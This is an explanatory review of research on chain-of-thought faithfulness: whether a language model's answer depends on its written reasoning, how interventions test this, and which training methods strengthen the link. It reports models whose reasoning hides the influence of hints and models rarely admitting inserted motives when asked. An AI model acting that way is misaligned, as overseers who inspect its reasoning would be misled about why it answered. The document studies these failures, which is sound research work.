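# Training and inference methods that make a language model's reasoning depend on its instructions and its answer depend on its reasoning

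## Instruction, reasoning and answer as a causal chain

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can draw on everything before it. Since about 2022, users have asked such models to write out some working before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought prompting, and many newer models do it unasked. The working often makes the answers more accurate, and it also gives people something to inspect. A teacher can see where a sum went wrong, and an operator can scan the text for signs that a model is cheating at its task.

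Inspecting a model's reasoning only helps if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the reasoning does not necessarily cause the answer just because the model writes it first.

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study cause and effect among three variables in a solved problem. The instruction, Z, is the whole prompt, including the task description, any worked examples and the question. The reasoning, X, is the text the model writes before its answer, and the answer, Y, is the final output. In their example, Z is an instruction to act as a maths teacher and find the sum of 625126 and 542611. X is the digit-by-digit addition, starting with 6 + 1 = 7 in the ones place and 2 + 1 = 3 in the tens.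 Y is the last line, which gives the total as 1167737.

Someone doing this sum on paper follows a chain, Z → X → Y. The problem (Z) determines the steps (X) and the steps determine the total (Y), so an error in the steps makes the total wrong. A language model can also take a direct path, Z → Y, because the question is still in its context when it writes the total. It can then work out the total from the question without using the steps it wrote.

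Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, a paper on one of the later remedies, put the difference in symbols. An ordinary model produces reasoning x and answer y from instruction z according to

$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\; p(y \mid z, x).$$

The last factor contains the instruction z as well as the reasoning x, which allows a direct path from instruction to answer. For a faithful chain they require $p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x)$, meaning that, given the reasoning, the answer y does not depend on the instruction. They stress that the instruction should still influence the answer, but only through the reasoning.

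### Four structures

Bao and colleagues focused on two possible causal links to the answer, one from the reasoning and one from the instruction. Each can be present or absent, which gives four possible structures.

In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. A reader can then treat the written reasoning as the process that produced the answer. An error in the reasoning can affect the answer, and correcting the error should correct the answer.

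In a common cause structure, the instruction causes both the reasoning and the answer, but neither of those affects the other. The reasoning is then an explanation for an answer that the model reached some other way. Its steps can be wrong when the answer is right, or vice versa, and improving them will not improve the answer.

In full connection, the answer depends on both the instruction and the reasoning. This is roughly what one would expect by default from a model in which every token can depend on every earlier token, and Bao and colleagues describe it as a mixture of reasoning and explaining. A reader can't tell from the text how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

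In isolation, the answer depends on neither the instruction nor the reasoning. Bao and colleagues suggest that the answer is then settled by the question alone or by chance, but they do not explore this further. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which extends the analysis to reasoning models, likens isolation to reciting a memorised answer. The label can mislead, because Bao and colleagues kept the question constant in every experiment and altered only the text around it. If the question counts as part of the instruction, isolation looks like another form of the direct path from instruction to answer, and the reasoning is no more useful to a reader than it is under a common cause.

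### Finding the structure by intervening

Watching a model work cannot tell these structures apart. Good reasoning and right answers turn up together under a causal chain, and they can do so under a common cause too. The remedy is to intervene: set one variable by hand, leave the other alone, and see what happens to the answer. The standard notation for the resulting spread of answers is

$$P(Y \mid do(X)),$$

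where *do* separates reasoning that the experimenter put there from reasoning that the model happened to write. The average treatment effect measures how much difference the intervention made:

$$ATE = E(Y \mid do(X)) - E(Y).$$

E stands for the average. Since Bao and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, the effect is a change in accuracy. If corrupting the reasoning lowers accuracy from 0.742 to 0.018, the effect is −0.724.

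They intervened on the reasoning in two ways. For the four datasets with reference solutions, they gave the model correct reasoning and checked whether it reached the right conclusion. They also corrupted the model's own reasoning by replacing numbers with random digits in maths problems and negating the last third of the statements in logic problems. In earlier trials, negating statements at the beginning or in the middle had made little difference, and shuffling the names or steps had tended to make the model restart its reasoning. So on the logic tasks, the test mostly shows whether the answer follows the end of the reasoning.

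The experimenters also changed the instruction in two ways while keeping the reasoning fixed. In the first, GPT-4 rewrote the task description to have the model solve the problem in a different role, such as a chef following a recipe or a detective on a case. In the second, the experimenters added a cue of the form "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

The six tasks were addition, multiplication, GSM8K (school maths word problems) and three sets of logic questions (ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA). Bao and colleagues used 500 or 600 problems from each except FOLIO, which has only 204. They counted an effect as present when McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.01. This test suits cases where the same questions are answered twice. It ignores questions with the same result both times and checks whether changes in one direction, such as right to wrong, outnumber changes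 in the other by more than chance would explain.

GPT-3.5 gives the clearest contrast. These are its accuracies on two of the tasks:

| What the experimenters did | GSM8K | Six-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model's own reasoning) | 0.742 | 0.782 |
| Supplied correct reasoning | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Corrupted the reasoning | 0.018 | 0.764 |
| Reworded the instruction | 0.742 | 0.532 |
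| Added a wrong-answer cue | 0.746 | 0.228 |
| Added the cue and supplied correct reasoning | 1.000 | 0.198 |

On the word problems, the answer followed the reasoning and neither the new role nor the cue affected it, as expected in a causal chain. On addition, by contrast, corrupting the steps lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by less than two points, while a cue giving a stranger's wrong guess lowered it by 55. Even when given correct steps, the model usually got the total wrong if the cue was present.

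Part of the explanation may be that GPT-3.5 did not need the reasoning steps to do the addition. Bao and colleagues found that it got 96.2% of six-digit sums right when asked for the answer directly, but only 67.4% when it wrote out its reasoning first. In 64.8% of the additions, the steps contained an error but the total was right, and in only 2.6% were both correct. The prompt "let's think step by step" did not reliably produce steps in arithmetic, so the experimenters gave the model a template to fill in, which may be easier to disregard than reasoning that a model sets out in its own way.

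GPT-3.5 also showed a causal chain on FOLIO, and full connection on the other three tasks. These labels depend on statistical significance, and therefore partly on sample size. A 1.7-point drop from a cue on ProofWriter counted as an effect, but a 2.5-point drop from a cue on FOLIO did not, most likely because FOLIO has a third as many questions.

The same label can also cover very different behaviour. GPT-4 on GSM8K counts as a causal chain, but corrupting its reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 0.948 to 0.932, which was not significant. It gets the label because correct reasoning raised its accuracy by 5.2 points. Fu and colleagues, who used only corrupted reasoning, classified the same model on the same task as isolation.

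### What changed the structure, and what did not

Bao and colleagues ran the analysis on four models, which gave 24 pairs of model and task.

| Model | Causal chain | Common cause | Full connection | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | addition, FOLIO, LogiQA | GSM8K, ProofWriter | multiplication |
| Llama 2 70B | none | none | GSM8K, ProofWriter, addition, multiplication | FOLIO, LogiQA |
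| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, FOLIO | addition | LogiQA, ProofWriter, multiplication | none |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K, multiplication | addition | ProofWriter | FOLIO, LogiQA |
| Pairs in all | 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Only four of the 24 pairs show a causal chain from instruction to reasoning to answer. Larger models did slightly better, but only up to a point. Neither Llama model produced a causal chain, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced two each, even though GPT-4's average accuracy was 41% higher in relative terms. On addition, GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5, reaching a correct total after faulty steps in 74.4% of cases. A year earlier, Lanham and colleagues had found something similar in a different family of models. On seven of their eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer less often in a 175-billion-parameter model than in a 13-billion-parameter one.

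The causal structures do help predict how often the reasoning is right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. This mismatch occurred in 65% to 74% of cases where Bao and colleagues found a common cause, compared with 0% to 18% for causal chains. The range for full connection was 6% to 44%, which overlaps with the range for chains. But both common-cause pairs in the comparison involve addition, so the gap between common causes and chains may be due as much to addition as to the causal structure.

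They then looked at three things developers and users already do to models. Putting worked examples in the prompt seemed to help. With two examples, the average effect of the reasoning on GPT-3.5's answers rose from 0.208 to 0.251, and that of the instruction fell from 0.122 to 0.059. Six more examples brought no further gain. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because most of the fall came from addition, where the instruction's effect dropped from 0.408 to 0.104, while on ProofWriter and FOLIO it grew. The averages also don't show whether an effect raised or lowered accuracy. On addition with two examples, correct reasoning lowered accuracy by 12.8 points and corrupted reasoning raised it by 6.2, and both count towards dependence on the reasoning.

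Bao and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral-7B with two descendants, one after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example outputs that the model learns to reproduce) and one after preference optimisation (training on pairs of outputs so that the preferred one becomes more likely). The effect of the reasoning on the answer fell from 0.204 in the base model to 0.179 with fine-tuning and 0.138 with preference optimisation. The direct effect of the instruction rose from 0.111 to 0.156 with fine-tuning, then fell to 0.066 with preference optimisation. Bao and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training weaken the causal structure, which is a bit too simple, since preference optimisation also roughly halved the instruction's direct effect. The comparison also covers only one small model, whose base version got 0.2% of the sums right. The developers of these versions were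 training general assistants without trying to tie answers to reasoning, so the result does not count against fine-tuning on data built for that purpose.

Bao and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not produce the ideal chain, and they called for new techniques to produce it. In an appendix they suggested training on counterfactual examples and adding causal constraints to training. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) diagnosed a similar problem the same year and built a training method to address it. In their tests, GPT-4 changed its answer only about 30% of the time when they gave it reasoning that led to a different answer.

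These findings are about models from 2023, which lacked the long thinking phase that reasoning models now go through before they answer, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The questions and vocabulary remain more relevant, and much of the later work on training methods still starts from the same three variables of instruction, reasoning and answer.

### Two demands in one phrase

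Reasoning that depends on the instruction should meet two requirements. First, relevant content in the prompt should shape the reasoning, so changing the numbers in an addition problem should change the steps. Second, irrelevant content should not affect the answer. For example, giving the model the role of a chef or including a stranger's guess should not change its answer to 625126 + 542611.

A model can meet only one of the two demands, resisting cues in the prompt and satisfying Z → X → Y. A model that ignored its prompt would be immune to every cue but useless. If a model instead worked every cue into its reasoning and answered accordingly, it would satisfy Z → X → Y but still answer B because the prompt said a professor had chosen B.

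Both instruction swaps in Bao and colleagues' study bear on the second demand. They change things that should not matter and leave the question the same. The experiments tested only the arrows that point into the answer, not the arrow from instruction to reasoning. When a pair is labelled "causal chain", we therefore know that its reasoning decides its answer, but not whether that reasoning came from the right parts of the prompt.

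### Five basic tests

Later papers usually rely on a few simpler tests instead of repeating Bao and colleagues' whole design. Each test makes one change and compares the answers before and after.

- Early answering: the experimenter cuts the reasoning off before the first sentence, then after the first, then after the second, and asks for an answer each time. Lanham and colleagues, who introduced the test, plot how often the early answer matches the final one and take the area over that curve, so a higher score means that the model needed more of its reasoning.
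- Filler tokens: the experimenter replaces the entire reasoning with dots and asks again. A high share of changed answers suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered.
- Indirect effect: the experimenter keeps the question and swaps in different reasoning. Paul and colleagues ask whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan but supply reasoning about Poseidon and Neptune, both gods of the sea, and a model that follows its reasoning should switch from no to yes.
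- Direct effect: the experimenter keeps the reasoning and swaps the question, asking about Neptune above reasoning that discusses Vulcan. If the answer changes, the new question must have reached it without passing through the reasoning, so here a low score is the good one.
- Adding a cue: the experimenter puts a hint in the prompt, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B", and sees whether the answer moves to B. Many studies then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

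The dots have changed jobs since 2023. Lanham and colleagues first used them to find out whether extra length alone made answers more accurate, and it did not. The scoring of the two swaps also varies between papers. Write $Y_{ij}$ for the answer to instruction *i* with reasoning *j*, where 0 marks the original and 1 the replacement. Paul and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy, $E[Y_{00} - Y_{01}]$ for the indirect effect and $E[Y_{00} - Y_{10}]$ for the direct one. Wang and colleagues count how many of M answers change at all, right or wrong:

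$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}'_i \neq \hat{y}_i],$$

with $\hat{y}_i$ for the original answer and $\hat{y}'_i$ for the answer after the swap. They score filler tokens in the same way.

### Dependence and disclosure

Checking if the reasoning mentions a hint measures disclosure, meaning whether the reasoning states which parts of the prompt affected the answer. The other checks measure dependence, meaning whether the answer changes when someone changes the reasoning but not the instruction. People use "faithful" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

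If a cue changes a model's answer to B and the reasoning never mentions the cue, the cue could have affected the answer directly or through the reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, illustrate the direct path with a case in which the reasoning stays nearly the same as it was without the cue, but the answer changes. On the other path, the cue changes the reasoning so that it supports B, and the answer follows from it. The answer then depends on the reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't disclose the cue's influence. Jia and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, noting that reasoning can be necessary to an answer and still omit prompt information that mattered.

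Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, showed that a hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. They gave three small models various cues, including a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. When a cue flipped the answer, the reasoning failed to acknowledge it at least 80% of the time, according to a judge model. The judge overlooked many real mentions, so the true figure may be lower. They then took reasoning that a model had written under the professor's hint without mentioning it, and placed it after the same prompt with the hint removed. The probability of the hinted answer still shifted measurably, for every model on every task. The hint's direct effect on the answer, bypassing the reasoning, was often about as strong, so the hint usually acted through both routes.

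Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found a wider gap by inserting text into the models' reasoning. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a thought about leaving Einstein out. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of ordinary answers, but in only 7% to 44% after the insertion, depending on the model and on how reasonable the inserted excuse sounded. The answers therefore depended strongly on the reasoning. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. When the inserted motive was hatred of humans, the three models admitted it in 1%, 5% and 18% of replies; with milder excuses, the figures were 14%, 35% and 71%. These figures measure honest replies to a later question, not honest mentions in the reasoning itself, and the influence to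 be admitted came from the reasoning rather than the prompt.

A model's reasoning may also attribute the answer to a cue that had no effect on it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) therefore reward reasoning that mentions a cue's influence when the cue changed the answer, and reasoning that mentions no influence when it did not. They take no position on which evidence a model should use, so a model trained this way may defer to Stanford professors as much as before, provided that it states this in its reasoning.

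## The view that the reasoning must first be tied to the instruction

Suppose a model is asked to add 625126 and 542611, but copies the first number into its reasoning as 625162 and then adds correctly. The total is wrong, but it follows from the reasoning, and corrupting the steps would change it, so the model would pass a test of whether its answer depends on its reasoning. Making the answer depend more on the reasoning won't fix the error, because the model made it when copying from the instruction. The same is true of a model that overlooks a user's budget, then reasons carefully and recommends a holiday the user can't afford.

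A model can sometimes reach the right answer directly from the prompt despite bad reasoning, as when GPT-3.5 gave correct totals after faulty steps in Bao and colleagues' addition test. Forcing the totals to follow from those steps would have made most of those correct totals wrong. This is a reason to improve the reasoning before making answers depend on it. However, faulty steps can come from poor arithmetic as well as from ignoring the prompt, so the argument favours tying the reasoning to the instruction first only if ignoring the prompt is a common fault.

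### How often reasoning departs from the prompt

In mathematics, models often seem to reason about a different problem from the one they were given. *From Abstract to Contextual* tested 61 models on competition problems rewritten in two ways. One version put the problem into a realistic story without making the reasoning harder, and the other turned explicit conditions into sub-problems that the model had to solve first. Open-source models lost 13 points of accuracy on the stories and 34 on the sub-problems, while proprietary models lost 13 and 20. Most of the errors came from setting up the wrong problem.

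Models also override conditions that the prompt states explicitly. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) altered competition problems and well-known puzzles so that the familiar method no longer applied. A river-crossing puzzle, for example, would no longer need the usual method if the boat could hold everyone. Reasoning models often used the familiar method anyway and reached wrong conclusions. They sometimes over-interpreted the conditions, distrusted the input, or attended to only part of the instruction.

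In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' reasoning follows explicit rules that a program can check. They paired 300 maths, science and common-sense questions with six kinds of rule: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capitals, or use no commas. They tested six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. For comparison, they applied the same rules to an explanation that each model wrote in its response, after it had finished thinking.

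On average, the models followed instructions in 57.3% of their responses but only 15.6% of their reasoning. No model reasoned in JSON or in capitals when told to. The best model overall, Qwen3-235B, followed instructions in 25.0% of its reasoning and 78.7% of its responses. Compliance was lower on the harder question sets.

Even these low scores slightly overstate how well the models follow instructions. The requested language was English in 14 of the 52 language cases, so a model that always reasons in English would score 27% on that rule without following the instruction. Kwon and colleagues also chose the word limits so that a model ignoring them could still pass about a fifth of the time. They suspect that training causes the low scores, since developers reward reasoning models at scale for verifiable answers and give little attention to the reasoning.

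*MathIF*, the benchmark that Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, shows a related cost of that training. It attaches one to three rules, such as a required keyword or closing phrase, to each of 420 maths problems. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every rule in 50.71% of its responses. The researchers also trained four smaller models to reason and measured compliance before and after. The largest drop came in Qwen2.5-7B:

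| Training given to Qwen2.5-7B | Obeyed every rule | Average maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.48% | 28.39% |

The other three models started at 10% or below and lost about two points at most. Fu, Gu and colleagues think that long reasoning puts too much text between the rule and the answer. To test this, they repeated the rule at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed the rule 59.29% of the time instead of 43.81%, but its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%, and two smaller models lost 9 and 22 points of accuracy. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) fits this explanation, since it found across 15 models that reasoning before answering could reduce compliance and that the models attended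 less to the constraints in the prompt while writing the response.

*MathIF* is weaker evidence for this view than it appears, because it checks the response and not the reasoning. If the instruction is to end with a certain phrase, a model could comply by copying the phrase from the prompt into its answer, even if its reasoning did not address the question.

### Form and content

*ReasonIF* does examine the reasoning, and Kwon and colleagues tried to raise the scores by supervised fine-tuning. They collected reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and edited it to follow the rules. Simple programs put the text in capitals, removed its commas, wrapped it in JSON or added the disclaimer, and GPT-4o translated or shortened it for rules about language or length. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B on its own edited reasoning.

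| GPT-OSS-20B | Rules obeyed in the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| After 238 examples | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| After 715 more | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The model followed instructions better but became less accurate. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, since the training and test questions came from different sources. They present the method as a first step.

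The way they built the data also limits what the gain can show. A program that capitalises a paragraph doesn't change its argument, so if the original misread the question, the capitalised version does too, and it still passes the check. All six rules concern language, length or format, so a model could score 100% without using any of the numbers in the problem. If a model reasons in Hindi when asked, that is evidence that the words "in Hindi" affected its reasoning, but not that the rest of the prompt did.

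Breaking a format rule is equally weak evidence that a model's reasoning ignores the question. A model that uses commas despite a ban may still have read the question closely, and DeepSeek-R1 followed every language request but never wrote its reasoning in capitals when asked. A better test of whether Z depends on X would be to change a condition in the problem and check whether the relevant step changes too. Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles come closer to this test than any format rule does.

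Letting users control the style of a model's reasoning may even make that reasoning weaker evidence of how the model works.

### Training the reasoning to use the prompt

The most direct remedy is to make the model list what the problem gives before solving it. *FoCus* (Lin, Sun and Weng, 2025) has a model first list the problem's conditions and then reason from that list, and uses the resulting text for supervised fine-tuning. On four reasoning benchmarks, this raised average faithfulness scores by up to 22.95%, 31.05% and 29.4% for three models with seven or eight billion parameters, compared with the original models and with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues, who use *FoCus* as a baseline for CASE, object that a model can still take its answer directly from the question, even after copying out every condition and reasoning from the list.

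*Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea without training. It separates extracting information from reasoning, though the aim is to save tokens.

A model that lists the conditions can still invent one in a later step. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in open-book questions, where the answer should come from a passage in the prompt. It calls a sentence faithful if the passage supports it, which concerns the link from Z to X and not the link from X to Y. Small reasoning models do badly by this standard. On questions about news articles, the passage supported 67.4% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but only 6% of its reasoning was free of unsupported sentences. Many of those sentences had little to do with the answer, and the 6% figure rose to 39.1%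 when the researchers counted only the steps that mattered most to the answer.

Unsupported reasoning steps can matter even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues took correct answers whose reasoning contained unsupported steps and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about those steps. The model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of the new questions. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers had five questions written for each example and kept the one that caused the most errors. But the result shows that some of the unsupported steps were real misreadings of the passage that happened not to affect the first question.

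Their training method, FaithRL, is a form of reinforcement learning that works sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A separate checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with the passage.
3. At the first unsupported sentence, the program cuts the reasoning and keeps the part before it.
4. The model continues from that point, which gives two attempts with the same beginning and different endings.
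5. If the answer is wrong, the whole attempt scores −1. If it is right, each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported one −1, less penalties for repetition.

The shared beginning is what lets the training find the bad step. Let *R* be the reward of the first attempt and *R′* that of the second. The shared sentences receive the average, $(R + R')/2$, and the two endings receive

$$-\frac{R' - R}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad +\frac{R' - R}{2}.$$

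If the first attempt earns −1 and the second earns 1, the shared part gets 0, the unsupported ending −1 and the new ending 1. The model therefore isn't penalized for the correct sentences before its mistake. The penalties for repetition stop the model from collecting rewards by restating the passage in true sentences that don't advance the reasoning.

FaithRL changes the model's weights. Averaged over three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, it beat the best competing method by 7.29% in accuracy and 1.73% in the share of supported answers. The effect on the reasoning was larger. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of unsupported sentences behind correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, as judged by a model other than the one that supplied the rewards. Most of the gain in supported answers came from cutting and resampling. Without that step, the passage supported 67.2% of the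 answers, compared with 79.8% with the full method and 66.2% before training.

Support in the passage is only as reliable a standard as the passage itself. If the passage contains a planted falsehood, a sentence that repeats it counts as supported. FaithRL strengthens the link from Z to X but does not teach the model which parts of Z it should use.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) ties the reasoning to a written set of rules. The researchers gave a model user requests and the relevant safety rules, and had it write reasoning that referred to the rules. They used a judge model, which also had the rules, to select the best examples. They then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that it learned to recall the rules and reason from them. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the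 judge to score its answers. They hid the reasoning from the judge at this stage to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

This method also changes the model. OpenAI trained o1 this way, and it resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the rules) and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, although the two models differ in many other ways. The method fits the causal chain poorly because the rules are no longer in the prompt when people use the model. They are in the weights instead of Z, so an experimenter can't swap them by editing the instruction. A rule quoted in the reasoning also may not have determined the answer.

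### Steering, repairing and selecting reasoning

Other methods do not change the model's weights. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that inserts guidance into the reasoning while the model produces it. For instance, the program might start the reasoning with a first-person sentence about the rule the model has to follow, and the model continues from there. On open DeepSeek-R1 models, this raised accuracy on instruction-following tasks by up to 6.7% and the refusal rate for unsafe requests by 40%, compared with ordinary prompting.

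Inserting the rule into the reasoning very likely affects the answer, since Hao and colleagues could strongly steer answers by inserting a thought about leaving out Einstein. The gain is useful, but the operator supplies the link from instruction to reasoning. The inserted sentence is therefore no evidence of whether the model would have taken up the rule unaided.

Another option is to rewrite the weak steps after the model finishes its reasoning. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, call this causalizing the chain. A model scores from 0 to 100 how much the earlier steps contribute to the current step and how much they contribute to the answer. If the weighted average of the two scores falls below a threshold, the model is given a suitable role, such as economist for an economics question, and told that the step is wrong. It then proposes replacements and picks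 the best one. This repeats until the step passes.

The method scores the first step separately for its effect on answering the question. This score is the part of the method that bears on the link from Z to X. It makes sense because if the first step misses the question, the later steps build on a mistake. Fu, Ding and colleagues tested the method on maths solutions with errors marked by human experts, and report that it corrected common errors between steps and significantly improved the models' reasoning.

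Their scores are less causal than the name implies. The formulas use the *do* notation for interventions, but the program prompts a model to estimate a step's effect and records the number, without removing the step to see what changes. If the model overrates its own work, it will also overrate the effect of its steps.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, try to correct for exactly that bias. Instead of asking a model to grade its reasoning, they ask it to choose between two versions. The program cuts the reasoning after some step and has a model write a second ending with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step or a wrong operation. The model then compares the original ending with the flawed one. Since a model wrote both and they share a beginning, a general fondness for its own style should not favour either. With *L* steps and *K* kinds of flaw, the score is the share of comparisons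 that the original wins:

$$F = \frac{1}{K(L-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\text{original beats flaw } k \text{ after step } i].$$

Sun and colleagues multiply *F* by a second score, which measures how confidently the model judges that the reasoning leads to the correct answer, and select the finished attempt with the highest product. In one of their examples, a model had to evaluate 1 raised to a very large power. One attempt correctly answered 1 but included the irrelevant fact that any number to the power of 0 is 1, and it scored only 0.596.

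*FACT-E* changes which output the user sees but leaves the model unchanged. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems from 78.69% to 86.61%. It helped less elsewhere. On GSM8K, the same model's accuracy fell from 92.40% to 91.80% with the full method, though it rose to 93.98% with a version that checks fewer steps. The gains come from choosing among several attempts, and they don't show that the answer in the chosen attempt came from its reasoning. Most of the method also compares one step with the next without checking whether either properly addresses the question.

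### Which link to repair first

The view is right that making an answer depend on reasoning is worth little when the reasoning is about the wrong problem. Evidence that models misread problems and override conditions supports this view better than their poor scores for commas and capitals. FaithRL shows that training can make small models stay closer to the text they are given.

It is less clear that this repair has to come first. While the direct path from the instruction to the answer is open, a model can reread the conditions of the problem when it answers, so its reasoning doesn't need to include them. One result from Nie and colleagues suggests this. They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a response only for a correct final answer. The share of supported answers rose from 66.2% to 77.3%, but unsupported steps in the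 reasoning became more common. If the model had been unable to consult the passage when it answered, a condition missing from its reasoning would also have been missing from its answer, and the same reward would have encouraged it to write the condition down.

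## The view that rewarding correct answers is enough

Nie and colleagues' last result casts doubt on the common assumption that outcome-based reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training reasoning models, will repair the link from reasoning to answer as a side effect. Some researchers expect this because, they argue, a model that writes useful steps and follows them gets more answers right than one that ignores its useful steps or one that copies someone else's guess from the prompt. Rewarding correct answers should therefore teach models to follow their reasoning, without anyone having to define faithfulness or measure it during training.

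The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and a program checks each final answer. The update then makes the whole text of the better responses, including the reasoning, more likely and that of the worse ones less likely. Suppose a model attempts 625126 + 542611 eight times and gets three right. If those three are the ones where it carried the digits correctly, correct carrying becomes more common. But if the model got the total directly from the question every time, without using its written steps, correct totals would be as likely after bad steps as after good ones, and the reward would not improve the steps. The argument that rewarding correct answers is enough therefore works only for problems where the written steps help the model reach the answer.

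### More causal chains in reasoning models

The main evidence for the view comes from Fu and colleagues, who split the text before the answer into two variables, T and X. T is the thinking, the long draft in which a reasoning model tries out ideas and backtracks, and X is the tidy set of steps it writes afterwards. Fu and colleagues put random content into T and X in turn, and separately added a wrong-answer cue to the instruction. They counted an effect of either T or X on the answer as an effect of the reasoning.

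A model with 90% accuracy has further to fall than one with 70%, so they also divided each effect by the largest fall possible:

$$\text{relative ATE} = \frac{ATE}{\text{largest possible } ATE}.$$

DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 99.0% of three-digit multiplications right. Random content in the steps cut its accuracy to 65.2%, a relative drop of 34.1%. Random thinking cut accuracy only to 98.8% and the cue only to 98.2%. Neither drop was significant, so the pair counts as a causal chain. The thinking may still have mattered a great deal, because the experimenters kept the steps fixed and so could not see whether it influenced the answer through them.

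They tested ten models on six tasks each:

| Models | Main training | Tasks with a causal chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B | human feedback | 2 of 6 each |
| Llama 2 7B | human feedback | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 3 of 6 |
| Three distilled reasoning models | fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 3 of 6 each |
| DeepSeek-R1 | fine-tuning and outcome-based reinforcement learning | 5 of 6 |
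| QwQ-32B | outcome-based reinforcement learning | 5 of 6 |

The average is 30% for the five ordinary models and 63% for the five reasoning models. Among the reasoning models, the three distilled ones average 50% and the two trained with reinforcement learning average 83%. The fairest comparison is between three models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The instruction-tuned and distilled versions each have three chains, although only the distilled one writes out long reasoning before answering, while QwQ-32B has five. Long reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the chain, and reinforcement learning is the likelier cause.

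That comparison still rests on only two tasks. The labels are also less stable than the percentages suggest. Bao and colleagues' study and this one share four models and the same six kinds of task, but seven of the 24 labels differ. GPT-4's label changed on GSM8K and on ProofWriter, where it went from full connection to causal chain. Llama 2 70B went from no causal chains to two. The later study used only corrupted reasoning and wrong-answer cues, which probably explains much of the change. If a different choice of interventions can change seven of 24 labels, a difference of two tasks in six is at most suggestive.

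### What changed during training

Fu and colleagues also trained models themselves, which is better evidence because they could compare the same model before and after. They ran GRPO for 2,000 steps on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using only maths word problems. The number of causal chains rose from one to four, and average accuracy from 0.59 to 0.62. Three of the four chains were on logic tasks, which the training never touched. The relative effects behind those labels look less tidy:

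| Task | Effect of the reasoning, before → after | Effect of the cue, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% |
| ProofWriter | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% |
| FOLIO | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% |
| LogiQA | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% |
| Average | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |

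All three new chains appeared because the cue lost its influence. On two of them, MATH500 and ProofWriter, the answer depended less on the reasoning than before. LogiQA changed category when the cue's effect fell by 1.2 points. And on addition the cue became almost three times as strong. The argument predicts a stronger link from reasoning to answer, and this model mostly got a weaker direct path instead. (A smaller effect of corrupted reasoning could also be good news, if the model had learned to notice planted errors and repair them. The test can't distinguish that from ignoring the reasoning.)

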